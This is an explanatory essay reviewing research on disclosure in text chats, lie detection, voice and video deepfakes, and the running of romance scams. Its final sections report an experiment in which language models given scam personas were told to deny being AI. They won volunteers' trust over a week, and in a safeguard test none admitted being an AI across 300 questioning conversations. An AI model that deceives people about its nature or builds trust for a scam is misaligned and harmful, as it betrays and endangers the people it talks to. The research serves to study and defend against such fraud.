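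A 2011 paper by the same three researchers, about the same experiment, offers one reason why a confidence seems more intimate in text. People who typed were more likely to attribute the partner's confidences to the relationship between them, and those who did so tended to feel closer to the partner. A student might think "she told me this because she trusts me" when the partner would have said it to anyone. Like the idealisation described earlier, this is a way of filling gaps favourably. Kashian, Jang and colleagues (2017), in *Self-disclosure and liking in computer-mediated communication*, again found that such explanations link a partner's disclosure to liking, but the explanations did not lead people to disclose anything in return. A person can therefore come to like someone who confides in them without confiding in return.

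This research suggests that a manipulator does better by confiding first than by waiting for the other person to open up. A scammer can invent a dead wife, and the story can still seem like a sign of trust. Chatbots can produce confidences too. *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions* (Cox, Jacobsen and van Berkel, 2025) cites earlier experiments in which chatbots that disclosed things about themselves encouraged users to do the same.

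### Why surveys disagree with experiments

*Reflecting on Connecting*, a 2017 meta-analysis by Erin Ruppel and colleagues, covers studies that compared disclosure online and face to face. It is evidence against the idea that text generally makes people more open. Surveys showed more disclosure face to face, and the pooled experiments did not show a general advantage for text that could offset this.

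In surveys, people report how much they disclose in their own lives, where they choose both the partner and the channel. Most people see their closest friends and relatives in person, and they may save a serious conversation for when they next meet. A survey that finds more disclosure face to face may therefore reflect whom people see in person rather than an effect of the channel. Experimenters remove that choice by assigning strangers to a channel at random. This isolates the effect of the channel, but only for a first conversation between people who have nothing at stake and will probably never meet again.

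Experiments and surveys also count personal remarks differently. Suppose a spoken conversation contains sixty remarks, eighteen of them personal, and a typed conversation of the same duration contains thirty, twelve of them personal. The typed conversation has a higher proportion of personal remarks (40% against 30%), but the spoken one has more in total. Jiang and colleagues adjusted for the number of remarks, and Tidwell and Walther also compared proportions. Survey respondents are more likely to have the total in mind.

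A romance scam starts much like an experiment, with a stranger and no shared friends. After several months it is more like the relationships in the surveys, except that the victim cannot meet the partner. Chatbot users, like survey respondents, choose what to disclose and to whom, so a high rate of secrets in chatbot logs would not show that typing led people to share them. Some users may have gone to the chatbot because they already had something they could not tell anyone else.

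### Not seen, or not judged by a person?

Chatbot users have two reasons to feel safe. The program usually cannot see them, and they know that no person is listening. Changing from text to video removes only the first.

| | A person is listening | Only a machine is listening |
|---|---|---|
| The listener can see the speaker | Meeting in person, video call | Automated interviewer with a camera |
| The listener cannot see the speaker | Typed chat, telephone call | Text chatbot, smart speaker |

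A text chatbot differs from a friend across the table in both conditions, so an experimenter has to hold one constant to separate their effects.

*It's only a computer* (2014), by Gale Lucas and colleagues, tested whether people disclose more when they believe no person is listening. Participants took part in a health-screening interview with a virtual human on a screen. The researchers told some of them that a person was operating the character and others that it was automated. Participants who believed it was automated reported less fear of disclosing and less effort to make a good impression. They also showed sadness more intensely on their faces, and observers rated them as more willing to disclose. Both groups spoke rather than typed and saw the same kind of character, so believing that no person was listening was enough to make participants more open.

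The study by Lucas and colleagues cannot show how seeing a face affects disclosure, because the groups it compared did not differ in whether they saw one. Later researchers sometimes cite it as evidence about faces anyway. *The Adaptation Paradox* (Brandt and Wang, 2025) lists it among studies in which humanlike visual features reduced disclosure in sensitive settings such as counselling. Brandt and Wang's own experiment, a ten-minute typed chat with 162 American adults, gives no reason to think that a picture makes people hold back. In an exploratory analysis, conversations became somewhat more personal when users had generated an avatar for the chatbot themselves. But the picture could not see the users, and the difference may have come from making it.

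What people believe about the listener does not always matter this much. Von der Pütten and colleagues (2010) told people that a virtual character was either an avatar, which a person controls, or an agent, which a program controls. They also varied whether the character gave feedback while the person spoke. What people were told made hardly any difference to how they behaved or what they thought of the character, but the feedback affected both. Belief may have mattered more to Lucas's participants because people have more to be ashamed of in a health interview.

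Other experiments suggest that an artificial face is easier to talk to even when people think a person controls it. Kang and Gratch (2014) report that in their earlier work, people talked about themselves more to virtual characters described as avatars than to real humans in computer-mediated conversations. If the participants believed the description, they should have feared a person's judgment about equally in both cases. Perhaps they found it easier to talk without a real face reacting to them, which would also fit the emotibox results.

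Giving a machine a body can make people more guarded. In a 2008 experiment by Sara Kiesler and colleagues, either a robot or a similar character on a screen interviewed people about their health. People admitted less of their undesirable behaviour to the robot than to the character. No person was judging them in either case, so fear of human judgment alone would not explain the difference.

People do not generally tell machines more than they tell humans. *Comparing Self-Disclosure Themes and Semantics* (Chiang, Laban and colleagues, 2025) analysed three experiments, with 26, 27 and 61 participants, in which each person gave spoken answers to questions from a human, a small humanoid robot and a smart speaker. According to the paper, an earlier analysis of these conversations showed that people shared less with the machines than with the human in a single session. In other studies, people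 who had repeated sessions with a robot told it more over time. The questions in the three experiments concerned matters such as student finances and work-life balance, which most people can discuss without much shame. A listener who cannot judge has little advantage on such topics, and a human who listens well may be better company than a smart speaker.

Chiang and colleagues' new finding, that people talked about the same themes to all three listeners, is less informative than it sounds because all three asked about the same topics. In the first experiment, they asked about academic assessment, student finances and balancing university with life, and the computer sorted the answers into lecturers' feedback, finances and university life. The answers would have fallen into much the same groups unless people had refused to answer or changed the subject.

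People may also tell a chatbot more by text than by voice because of what they expect from a machine, a third reason that is unrelated to shame. *How to Communicate With AI Agents*, a research summary from the Marketing Science Institute, reports that people prefer to share information by voice with a human agent and by text with an AI, because they regard text as the more authentic way for a machine to communicate. But in marketing, "information" can mean routine details such as a delivery address, and a preference for typing does not show that people reveal more when they type.

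Users' sense of safety also depends on what they think will happen to their words. Cox and colleagues had people type to a chatbot in two sessions on different days. It introduced itself to some as a friendly stranger that would forget the conversation and so not judge them, and to others as a companion that would remember them. In one session it asked about loneliness and lost relationships, and in the other about tastes in things like music and cooking. When the painful questions came first, people felt more comfortable disclosing to the stranger. When the easy questions came first, that difference was no longer significant, and people enjoyed the companion more. Some found the companion intrusive unless they had first got used to it by talking about something harmless.

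The experiment measured how people felt about disclosing, so it does not show that they told the stranger more. But a few sentences about memory changed how safe people felt, even though both chatbots were equally invisible and artificial. Those sentences were not quite true, because the researchers logged what participants typed to both chatbots for debugging and word counts, though they did not read it. In a review chapter, Joinson and Paine list control over personal information among the issues that connect privacy with disclosure. Chatbot users have little of that control, because the operator can store everything they type even when the chatbot says it will forget.

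## Whether hearing or seeing someone helps to detect deception

Someone who confides in a partner they have never seen has to trust that the partner is who they claim to be and means what they write. Hearing or seeing the partner might seem to make lies easier to detect. According to communication researcher Levine (2018), people all over the world believe that liars avoid eye contact. If liars do give themselves away like this, text-only communication protects them by hiding the signs.

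A voice or a face could expose a deception in two ways. The speaker's manner might suggest that they are lying, though people are bad at detecting lies this way. The voice or face might also contradict what the speaker claims to be. For example, a man with a deep voice will have trouble passing as a woman on the telephone, even if he lies calmly.

### Reading lies from someone's manner

*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) pooled 206 reports in which 24,483 people judged whether strangers were lying. Usually half of the statements were lies, so guessing would have been right 50% of the time. The judges were right 54% of the time on average, recognising 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies. The best group in any of the studies averaged 73%.

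| What the judges saw or heard | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Silent video | 50.5% |
| Sound only | 53.0% |
| Video with sound | 54.0% |

Watching someone talk without hearing the words was almost useless for detecting deception. People who only read a transcript did better, and their accuracy did not differ significantly from that of people who heard the speaker, with or without a picture. These comparisons could have missed a small advantage for sound, but probably not a large one.

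In five comparisons, judges believed speakers more often when they saw and heard them than when they read the same kind of statement in a transcript. If that holds more widely, seeing and hearing a speaker makes people more trusting without making them much more accurate, contrary to the common belief.

Bond and DePaulo suggest that people imagine liars as tormented and fidgety, and suspect anyone who looks that way. On silent video, judges believed speakers who had a motive to seem honest 47% of the time and speakers with nothing at stake 54% of the time, across lies and truths combined. Speakers' motivation made no difference to how honest they sounded.

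These experiments leave out much of the evidence available to a deceived partner. The typical statement lasted 52 seconds, and Bond and DePaulo excluded studies in which the judge and the speaker already knew each other. Judges who had observed a speaker beforehand were somewhat more accurate (56% against 52%), so months of phone calls might help more than a single clip. But across studies, people also tended to believe familiar speakers more readily.

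### Liars who want to succeed

Text might still help the liars who try hardest. Hancock, Woodworth and Goorha examined this in a 2005 conference paper, *The Motivational Enhancement Effect*, and again in a 2010 journal article, *See No Evil*. For the 2005 paper, they had 74 pairs of students discuss four topics, such as a recent mistake, either in person or by typed chat. One member of each pair lied about two of the topics, after about five minutes of planning. To motivate half of these liars, the researchers told them that skill at lying predicts success in jobs and friendships. Afterwards the researchers warned the partners that they might have been lied to, and asked them to rate from 0 to 10 how truthful the other student had been about each topic.

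The medium made no overall difference to accuracy. Face to face, partners rated motivated liars' lies lower than their truths, but did not reliably distinguish unmotivated liars' lies from their truths. In chat the pattern reversed, and partners did not notice the motivated students' lies. Woodworth and colleagues propose that strong motivation makes liars tense, which shows in person, whereas in text a motivated liar can use the extra time to choose and edit their words.

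The idea is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Each of the four groups had only about 18 pairs. The statistical test for the reversal only just reaches significance. Its F value of 4.23 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.04, although the paper gives it as below 0.01. The researchers measured accuracy as the gap between a sender's rating of their own truthfulness and the partner's rating. The published averages imply that this gap was only about 0.1 points larger for motivated liars in chat than for unmotivated liars in person. Unmotivated liars in chat stood out because their partners judged them most accurately. The experiment therefore supports the idea that text exposes unmotivated liars as much as the idea that it protects motivated ones.

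In another experiment, one player divided money with a recipient and could lie about how much there was. According to *Deception, Detection, Demeanor, and Truth Bias in Face-to-Face and Computer-Mediated Communication*, recipients detected lies better by text chat than in person. Recipients who thought the other player had a dishonest manner became more suspicious, but this only made them worse at recognising the truth.

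Questioning people can expose deception better than watching them. In *Effects of Veracity, Modality, and Sanctioning on Credibility Assessment*, professionals interviewed people, in person or by video, who had been encouraged to cheat in a trivia game. The interviewers' accuracy ranged from 45% to 67%, but they obtained confessions in 58% of cases where the experimenter had approved the lie and 79% where nobody had. A romance scammer has far more to lose by confessing. People can also question a partner in writing, as Epstein did with Ivana.

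### Why people rarely look for the lie

Even Epstein, who knew such programs well, took two months to become uneasy about Ivana. Truth-default theory offers an explanation. Levine, who developed it, argues that people presume others are honest and stop doing so only in particular circumstances, such as when something makes them suspicious. This presumption makes communication efficient and is usually correct, because most people are honest most of the time, but it also leaves people vulnerable to the occasional liar.

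In most laboratory studies, half of the statements are lies, so the results don't show how well believing people by default works when lies are rarer. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) addresses this problem by reanalysing Bond and DePaulo's data. If only one statement in twenty were a lie, judges who recognised truths and lies at the rates Bond and DePaulo found would be right about 60% of the time, while someone who believed everything would be right 95% of the time. But someone who believed everything would always be wrong about a partner who lies in every message.

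People distrust text in general. Toma and Jiang (2016) found in *Lies in the Eye of the Beholder* that people think others lie more than they do themselves, and that they think this gap is wider in email and instant messaging than face to face. This general distrust need not make them suspicious of a particular person who sends them a kind message. In Woodworth's experiment, even after the warning, partners rated the lies an average of 6.9 out of 10 for truthfulness.

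A phone or video call could therefore help by giving the victim a first reason to be suspicious, even if it doesn't make anyone better at telling when someone is lying.

### What a voice or a face can contradict

Friends of the psychiatrist who posed as Joan could have told from his voice that he was a man in his fifties, even if they heard no guilt in it. Voices give information about identity, age and sex, and often about where someone grew up, and a live face can contradict a photograph. Noticing such a contradiction takes no special skill.

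An example with invented numbers shows how much a video call can reveal. Someone asks 200 online partners for a video call, and 100 of them are honest and 100 are scammers. Ninety of the honest partners appear and match their photographs, while the other ten decline because they are shy or have no camera. Only five of the scammers pass, because the rest look nothing like their photographs and make excuses. Of the 95 partners who pass, 90 are honest, so passing raises the probability that a partner is honest from 50% to about 95%. Of the 105 who decline, ten are honest, so declining lowers it to about 10%.

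Now suppose synthetic video lets 80 of the 100 scammers pass. If the honest partners behave as before, 170 people pass, and only 90 of them, about 53%, are honest. Thirty people refuse, ten of whom are honest.

| | Scammers who pass | Chance of honesty after a passed call | Chance of honesty after a refused call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without synthetic video | 5% | 95% | 10% |
| With synthetic video | 80% | 53% | 33% |

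How much a pass tells you depends on how much more often honest partners pass than scammers do. Honest partners pass 18 times as often in the first case, but barely more often in the second. A refusal keeps more of its value as evidence, because scammers are still twice as likely as honest partners to refuse. But someone who drops every partner who refuses will now be wrong about one in three of them.

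Repeated video calls add less evidence than they seem to, because software that gets a scammer through one call will probably get them through the next. Video calls also verify only identity, so a scammer who uses their own face and photographs will pass every time.

### How well people recognise synthetic voices and video

How much a call helps to detect deception now depends on how often people fail to notice that a voice or face is synthetic. In *Warning*, Mai, Bray and colleagues (2023) played real and synthetic speech recordings to 529 people, who correctly identified 73% of the synthetic ones.

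*Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video* (Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2024) reported five experiments with 2,215 people. A deepfake is a recording that software has fabricated or altered, here to make Joe Biden or Donald Trump appear to give a speech he never gave. In one experiment actors imitated the presidents' voices, and in a later one software generated them. In a third, the researchers showed people the software-voiced fakes, asked only what came to mind, and counted how many mentioned suspecting that the speech was fabricated.

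| What people received | Accuracy, voices by actors | Accuracy, voices by software | Fakes that people suspected without prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 57% | 58% | 7% |
| Sound only | 81% | 65% | 13% |
| Video with sound | 86% | 74% | 32% |

Hearing and seeing the speaker helped a great deal in these experiments, far more than in the research on lying. But the task here was to decide whether a recording was genuine, and a poor fake has flaws in its sound and picture that a transcript cannot contain. Participants also knew how both presidents look and sound, whereas a person who phones a new acquaintance has no real voice to compare with the one they hear.

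The first two columns of figures don't isolate the effect of switching to software voices, because the instructions and video quality also changed. In a direct comparison, people identified 83% of the videos with actors' voices as fake and 72% of those with software voices. When people were not prompted to look for fakes, which is closer to everyday life, two-thirds of the fake videos raised no suspicion. Groh and colleagues also found that real footage can make a false voice more believable. When they combined real footage with either the president's own voice or an actor's, people attributed the voice to an actor 45% of the time, compared with 55% when they heard only the audio.

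By 2025 an AI clone of an ordinary person's voice was hard to tell from the original. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, cloned 220 voices with a commercial service costing as little as five dollars a month. Listeners who heard a real voice followed by its clone judged them to be the same person about 80% of the time, though they rarely confused two similar-sounding people. Other listeners, who knew that some of the voices were artificial, identified 61% of the clones and 67% of the real voices. They did better when recordings were longer or unscripted, as speech in a real conversation would be.

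Voices cloned from a real person pass as human more often than invented ones. In an experiment reported in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025), listeners labelled 72% of human voices, 70% of clones and 39% of invented voices as human. A scammer with no particular person to impersonate could still clone the voice of any stranger of the right age and sex. However, Lavan and colleagues had removed breaths and other noises from all the recordings, so the listeners had less to go on than they would have had on a call.

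*Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) tested whether listeners could tell human from synthetic voices reading the same scam-call openings. They were right only 37.5% of the time, worse than guessing. With 22 listeners, two synthetic voices and two human speakers, the exact figure means little. It also fits poorly with the paper's other main result, that listeners had almost no ability to tell the voices apart, which would put them near 50%. Still, both results suggest that people can't rely on their ear to detect a synthetic voice.

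How well people spot fake video varies with the clip. The 24 viewers in *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* (2026) were right 81% of the time overall, but in one set of clips they caught only 46% of the fakes. In *Synthetic Realities* (Sarfraz, Karim and Kim, 2025), 87 people watched silent clips of film, historical and natural scenes. They recognised 43% of the clips that Google's Veo 3 had generated from written descriptions, and mistook 36% of the real clips for fakes.

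Live conversation is harder to fake than a recording. *Human or Machine?* (2026) tested systems that listen and answer aloud. Judges thought they were hearing a human 87% of the time when the conversation was between two English speakers, but less than 50% of the time for every system, and only 7% for the weakest.

People recognised a synthetic person even faster on live video. For *The DeepSpeak-Agentic Dataset* (Barrington, Bohacek and Farid, 2026), 200 people each had a video call with an AI agent instructed to present itself as human. Nobody had warned them. Afterwards, 80.5% said they had realised within ten seconds, and only 1% said they never had. These answers probably overstate detection, because asking how long it had taken them to realise revealed that there was something to notice, and few people like to admit that a machine fooled them. But participants also named specific flaws,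 above all unnatural movement and tone of voice. The agents took 3.8 seconds on average to reply, while English speakers in person usually leave gaps of about a quarter of a second.

In those calls, the picture was rated "unrealistic" more often than any other feature, and the conversation was rated "very realistic" most often. Many participants might therefore have taken longer to notice the deception in a text chat. By contrast, the best detection software that used only transcripts outperformed software that analysed the voice or the picture.

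As of mid-2026, a fully automated video caller was still much closer to the first row of the invented example than to the second. A human scammer who uses face-swapping software avoids the long pauses because a person is doing the talking. *DeepFake Detection in Dyadic Video Calls using Point of Gaze Tracking* (2025) describes software that swaps faces using a single photograph. The software took 11 to 12 minutes to process ten minutes of high-resolution video, and would be fast enough for a live call at a lower resolution.

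### Cues that leak and cues that someone chooses

A human deceiver who speaks on the phone cannot control everything the listener hears. A voice or a face can expose him because it is part of his body and he did not choose it to suit the person he is pretending to be.

The operator of a synthetic voice chooses how it sounds. The tool that Lavan and colleagues used to invent voices had settings for sex, age and accent, and the researchers generated another voice when one did not sound right. Listeners rated the invented voices as slightly more trustworthy than the human ones, at 58 against 54 on a 100-point scale, although they later identified most of the invented voices as artificial. Operators can also add hesitations deliberately. Bhatti and colleagues wrote "uh" and "um" into the scripts for their synthetic callers, and listeners used hesitations like these to judge whether a caller was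 human. A young woman's voice is good evidence of an unaided human caller's age and sex, but if the voice is synthetic, it may show only which settings the operator picked.

Both kinds of cue can occur in one call. Face-swapping software doesn't hide a scammer's pauses, accent or ignorance of a supposed home town. Fully generated personas may move stiffly and reply slowly, but these flaws reveal that a machine is involved rather than who is running it. They are unlikely to last, because companies that sell avatars for honest purposes have good reason to fix them.

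Users of an openly artificial companion know that it is not human, but they may still wonder whether it cares. A person's voice can shake involuntarily, which is partly why a shaking voice is convincing. If a companion's synthetic voice shakes, the same system that generates its words has produced the shaking, so it is no better evidence of feeling than the words are.

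## Romance scams: how the text conversation is run, by people and by language models

In a romance scam, someone pretends to love a person they have met online and then asks for money. Jean Booth, a 43-year-old American who had recently divorced and lost her job, sent more than $90,000 to "Donnie", who said he was a paratrooper. He wrote to her on a dating site in January 2025, and they exchanged 10,449 messages in 237 days, about 44 a day, without ever speaking by phone. Booth came to doubt him but kept paying (Linderman, 2026, *‘I want to cry, I want to vomit’*).

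Scammers may prefer text because it is cheap, because it is a good medium for deceiving people, or both. These explanations are easy to confuse, and people often cite scams like this one as evidence for the second.

### What the official figures count

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2026) received public reports of $1.48 billion in losses to romance scams in 2025, up 22% on the year before. Its consumer alert says "million", but that must be a misprint, because Global Dating Insights' *Romance Scams Outpace Other Fraud Types at $1.16 Billion* gives FTC data showing $1.16 billion for the first nine months alone. Linderman gives a lower total of $1.3 billion, based on the FTC data available to the Associated Press.

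The alert also mentions a loss of $2,020 per person, which can only be a median. In the third quarter of 2025, about 11,200 people reported losing a total of $398 million. The average loss was about $35,000, but the median was $2,218, so the half who lost least accounted for at most about 3% of the money. Most reported victims lose far less than Booth did, though a minority lose very large sums.

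The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists $929 million in losses to "confidence/romance" fraud in 2025, from 23,159 complaints. The category also includes calls from people posing as a relative in distress. This total can't be added to the FTC's, because the FBI passes complaints to the FTC's database.

In Britain, UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) counts £39.2 million lost in 6,335 romance scam cases in 2025, both records. The figures from UK Finance, the banks' trade body, cover only bank payments that victims authorised themselves and that its members reported. Victims made 9.7 payments on average, more than in any other type of scam it tracks, and got about two-thirds of the money back.

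All these figures are too low. The FTC's testimony to Congress, *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026), cites a study in which only 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau. Romance losses can't simply be multiplied by twenty to correct for this, because the study covered all kinds of consumer fraud. People who lose their savings probably complain more often than people who lose fifty dollars, but victims of a romance scam may be too ashamed to complain at all.

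Official categories also split up scams that begin the same way. In romance-baiting, the scammer builds an online relationship and then steers the victim into a fraudulent investment. The FBI counts cryptocurrency investment fraud separately from romance scams, at $7.2 billion, and says it starts through texts, social media, advertisements and dating apps. The FBI does not distinguish victims who thought they had found a partner from those who answered an advertisement, so the romance total may leave out a much larger sum.

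None of these figures measure how much of the courtship took place in writing. According to the FTC, nearly 60% of people who lost money to a romance scam in 2025 said it began on social media, but the conversation may then have continued in writing, by phone or both.

### Whitty's stages, and what typing adds to them

Monica Whitty, a psychologist who studies online fraud, interviewed 20 victims for *The Scammers Persuasive Techniques Model* (2013). In her model, the scam starts with the victim's wish for an ideal partner, and the scammer offers a profile that seems to match it. The scammer then grooms the victim by building trust and intimacy before the "sting", a request for money to deal with a crisis. If the victim pays, more crises follow. Some scammers also persuade victims to perform sexual acts in front of a webcam, and some victims later fall for another scam.

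Booth's experience followed most of this sequence. Donnie's photographs were of another man and came from a woman's Facebook page. Most of his excuses relied on his supposed job, since a soldier on secret missions can have almost no trace online, go silent for days, and cancel a FaceTime call because he has used up his bandwidth. These excuses would be harder to keep up for someone who had to talk on the phone every evening.

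During the grooming, texting let Donnie be part of Booth's life throughout the day, and she began to arrange her routines around their conversations. He took an interest in her cats, her sewing and her painful childhood. She told him early on that she found it hard to trust people, and whenever she later asked for proof, he treated the request as another sign of her distrust, and she apologised. Whitty describes the bond scammers build at this stage as hyperpersonal, Walther's term for a typed relationship that becomes closer than a comparable one in person.

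In February, Donnie said that his daughter's nanny would abandon the child unless he sent money. Booth wrote back that she had been warned about exactly this, and that he had executed it perfectly. He berated her for two days before she apologized and sent $7,800. Because she made her accusation in writing, he didn't have to answer at once, as he would have on the phone. He could take as long as he liked and ask someone else for advice, though nobody knows whether he did.

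Whitty compares what keeps victims paying to the near-wins that keep gamblers playing. Donnie was going to come home on April 1, then in two weeks, then by June, then in August. Each time, something stopped him, and Booth seemed to be one payment away from meeting him.

Booth's case also counts against the idea that text works mainly by hiding the truth. In April another woman who had exchanged messages with Donnie told Booth that his photographs had been "used A LOT", and Booth then found the originals. A few days later she drove to an address he had once given her for a money transfer and met Elizabeth, who believed she was Donnie's girlfriend and had borrowed heavily to support him. Shortly before finding the photographs, Booth had sent him a total of about $27,000, so roughly two-thirds of the money she sent him went after that. By then he had helped to separate her from her friends,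 and she was counting on moving into his house. A video call might have saved her in January, but by May she hardly needed more evidence.

### Hook, line and sinker

Many romance-baiting scams are run like call centres rather than by lone scammers. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders between 2022 and 2025. Most of the 115 low-level scammers they interviewed had survived trafficking into scam compounds, guarded sites in Southeast Asia where crime syndicates force people to work. The other 30 insiders included team leaders, compound managers, money launderers and AI specialists. The researchers identified more than 500 suspected sites in Cambodia, Myanmar, Laos and the Philippines. The FBI also attributes cryptocurrency investment scams largely to organised groups in Southeast Asia that use forced labour.

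Gressel and colleagues divide the scam into three stages: hook, line and sinker. In the hook, workers send large numbers of opening messages, often pretending to have the wrong number. They ask those who answer about their job, family, hobbies and investing experience, and the team decides whether each person is worth more time. Workers drop people who have little money, reply rarely or keep expressing doubts. Because the conversations are by text, one worker can screen dozens of people at once and loses little when someone stops answering.

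Workers write to the target every day for weeks or months, mirroring the target's interests and slowly building the picture of a wealthy, affectionate friend or lover. They follow detailed playbooks, and one survivor said workers only had to copy and paste scripted dialogue. Another survivor played a successful woman in the beauty industry, a job managers had chosen because most men would not ask many questions about it.

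Several people can play the same character more easily by text than by phone, where a new voice would give the change away. A new worker can read the earlier messages and continue in the same style. A man can write as a woman, and someone with poor English can translate each message before sending it. Handovers between workers were common, and 127 of the 145 insiders mentioned them.

In the sinker stage, senior specialists take over and introduce the victim to a fake investment site, which shows large profits and often pays out small withdrawals at first. When the victim later asks to withdraw money, the scammers invent fees and technical errors. Text probably matters less here, since the victim is looking at an account that seems full of money. The insiders said this stage needs the most skill, because the specialist has to read the victim's emotions and respond to resistance as it comes.

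The paper's best-known figure, that 87% of the labour goes into the hook and the line, comes from one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, which the researchers mapped using floor plans and staffing data. Other operations may divide the work differently. The interviews also overrepresent people who got out, because the researchers recruited through charities and survivor networks and accepted only people who were physically safe. Still, survivors from different compounds described the same division of labour, which they are unlikely to have invented.

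### Do the scams show that text deceives better?

The popularity of text among scammers is weak evidence that typed relationships are more persuasive than spoken ones, because text could be more profitable just by letting each worker court more people at once. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a worker can keep up 20 courtships by text, each with a 2% chance of payment, or 4 by phone, each with a 5% chance. Text would yield 0.4 victims on average and phone 0.2, so a syndicate would choose text even though each target is more than twice as likely to pay after a phone courtship.

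To find out whether scammers get more people to pay by text than by voice or in person, researchers would have to compare how many people paid in each group. Nobody can ethically run that experiment with real money, and the research described here makes no such comparison with real victims. Whitty interviewed people who had already learned that their lover was a fraud. They may remember warning signs more clearly than they noticed them at the time, and they can't speak for people who received the same messages and deleted them.

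Many scammers also use voice or video calls. The Irish Times (2025) reported the case of a woman called Mary, who asked for a video call to reassure herself. The man got angry, then agreed to a short, glitchy call, which convinced her that he was real. In an American case reported by AARP, an organisation for older people, the victim would call her daughter and put the man on the phone. The daughter thought he was an idiot but didn't suspect he was a crook. Whitty's model also includes webcams, but there the scammer mainly wants to see the victim.

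Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that syndicates routinely use face-swapping software for short "verification" calls. Each victim may get very few of these calls, and sometimes a stand-in appears instead. A brief call can help a scammer more than no call, because the victim may take it as evidence of honesty, though it is good evidence only if scammers usually fail such calls. Mary's bad connection seems to have hurt her by hiding flaws in the video and giving the man a reason to hang up.

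Booth's later experience offers something close to a comparison. After Donnie, she confronted another man who had messaged her, and he admitted that he was a Nigerian posing as an Englishman. They became friends, and he told her his name was Clinton and video-called her. A few weeks later he asked for money to buy shoes for a market stall, and she sent $400. He may have been telling the truth about the shoes, but if it was a scam, it worked even though he had confessed to the earlier deception and she had seen his face on live video.

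Text seems necessary for romance scams to operate at their present scale. Forced workers with scripts and translation software could not, at least until recently, court thousands of strangers by phone in languages they don't speak. Text would still let scammers run more conversations even if victims found it less moving than a voice.

### Who loses money

In 2025, people aged 60 or over made 44% of complaints to the FBI about confidence and romance scams and accounted for 63% of the losses. They made only 24% of complaints about cyber-enabled fraud in general, so these scams seem to affect them more, though the category includes grandparent scams, whose victims are mostly old by definition, and older people usually have more savings to lose. The FBI's report doesn't show how likely an older person is to fall for a scammer's messages, because no one knows how many older people received them.

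In *Do You Love Me?* (2018), Whitty compared victims of romance scams with people who had never fallen for a mass-market fraud. The victims tended to be middle-aged, well-educated women, and scored higher on impulsiveness. In 2014, Tom Buchanan and Whitty surveyed users of a dating site and members of a support site for victims. They found that people who tended to idealise romantic partners were more likely to have been scammed, which fits the earlier account of idealisation rather well.

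Both findings come from questionnaires that people answered after the fraud. Being defrauded by a lover may change how people describe their impulsiveness or their beliefs about love, and victims who join a support site may differ from those who tell no one. The link with idealisation might also hold for victims who met the swindler in person, in which case it would have little to do with text.

Insiders' accounts show that scammers look for people who have money, answer quickly and seem lonely, and drop the rest. Researchers who find that victims are trusting and responsive may therefore be measuring whom scammers chose to pursue as much as who is easily deceived. Someone equally vulnerable who was too busy to answer quickly that week would be missing from the data.

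Being scammed once also seems to attract more scammers. Days after Booth's visit, a man phoned Elizabeth, said there was a warrant for her arrest, and kept her on the line while she went to buy $700 in gift cards. A cashier stopped her.

### A week with two strangers

Most of the work in a romance scam is friendly typed conversation, which a language model could in principle do. Gressel and colleagues tested this by giving volunteers two partners to talk to on WhatsApp for seven days. The volunteers thought the study was about how people form relationships online, and did not know that one partner was a program. They had to talk to each partner for at least 15 minutes a day, using only text.

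Both partners had similar invented backgrounds and followed an agenda, based on scammers' playbooks, that moved over the week from light conversation to more personal matters. The researchers kept the conversations platonic. The human partners were university recruits with six hours of training. The program used two language models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, and had instructions to deny being an AI. It also waited before replying, made small typing errors, went offline at night and kept summaries of earlier days.

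The researchers enrolled 32 people, but 10 dropped out. The remaining 22 rated how much they trusted each partner and how connected they felt. They gave the language model higher ratings for overall trust (p = 0.007), emotional trust (p = 0.004) and connection (p = 0.020). Its ratings for reliability and for trust in online communication were also higher, but not significantly. Participants sent the language model 70 to 80% of their messages.

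On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. In the group of 22, 46% (ten people) did so for the language model and 18% (four people) for the human. Gressel and colleagues call this difference significant, but that depends on how many of the four also complied with the language model. Because the same people dealt with both partners, the right test compares the number who complied only with the language model with the number who complied only with the human. If all four also installed the language model's app, an exact test gives a p-value of about 0.03. If one of them did not, the p-value rises to 0.07.

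The requests also differed. The human recommended a puzzle game, while the language model recommended a productivity app that its character had mentioned two days earlier as a project they were helping with. Some volunteers may have found a productivity app more useful. The partners had also introduced themselves as members of the study team, so agreeing to install an app may have reflected trust in the university as much as trust in a new friend.

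The trust scores are better evidence, though it is unclear what they measure. One volunteer called the language model "a very good listener", and another found talking to it almost addictive. A program can reply at any hour without distraction, whereas the human partners were doing this as part of their job. The difference in attention alone might explain the gap in trust. That wouldn't matter to a scammer, since the workers in the compounds already spend their days giving targets attention.

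The comparison with real scammers is weaker still. The human partners had six hours of training, while workers in a compound get months of practice, and the researchers acknowledge that their partners probably underperformed real scammers. A week is also much shorter than Booth's eight months. The volunteers had agreed to talk, whereas real targets can ignore a stranger's first message. But both language models are old by the standards of late 2026, and a newer one would probably do better.

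Some volunteers had doubts. One asked whether the partner was using AI to answer, and believed the reply that he was typing between work projects. When the program forgot someone's name or introduced itself twice, an apology was enough. After the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly identified which one. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight, but the result also suggests that the messages contained usable clues that people had no reason to look for, as truth-default theory would predict.

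The experiment had no voice or video condition, so it can't show that text made people trust the language model more. It does show how easily an AI's flaws can go unnoticed in text. In the video calls described earlier, most people said they had recognised an AI agent within ten seconds. On WhatsApp, a pause of several minutes looks like the other person is busy.

### What the filters could and could not see

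Gressel and colleagues also tested whether existing safeguards would stop such a program. They gave three language models the same kind of persona, including the instruction not to reveal that it was an AI. They then asked each model five questions, such as whether it was a bot, twenty times each. None of the models admitted to being an AI in any of the 300 conversations.

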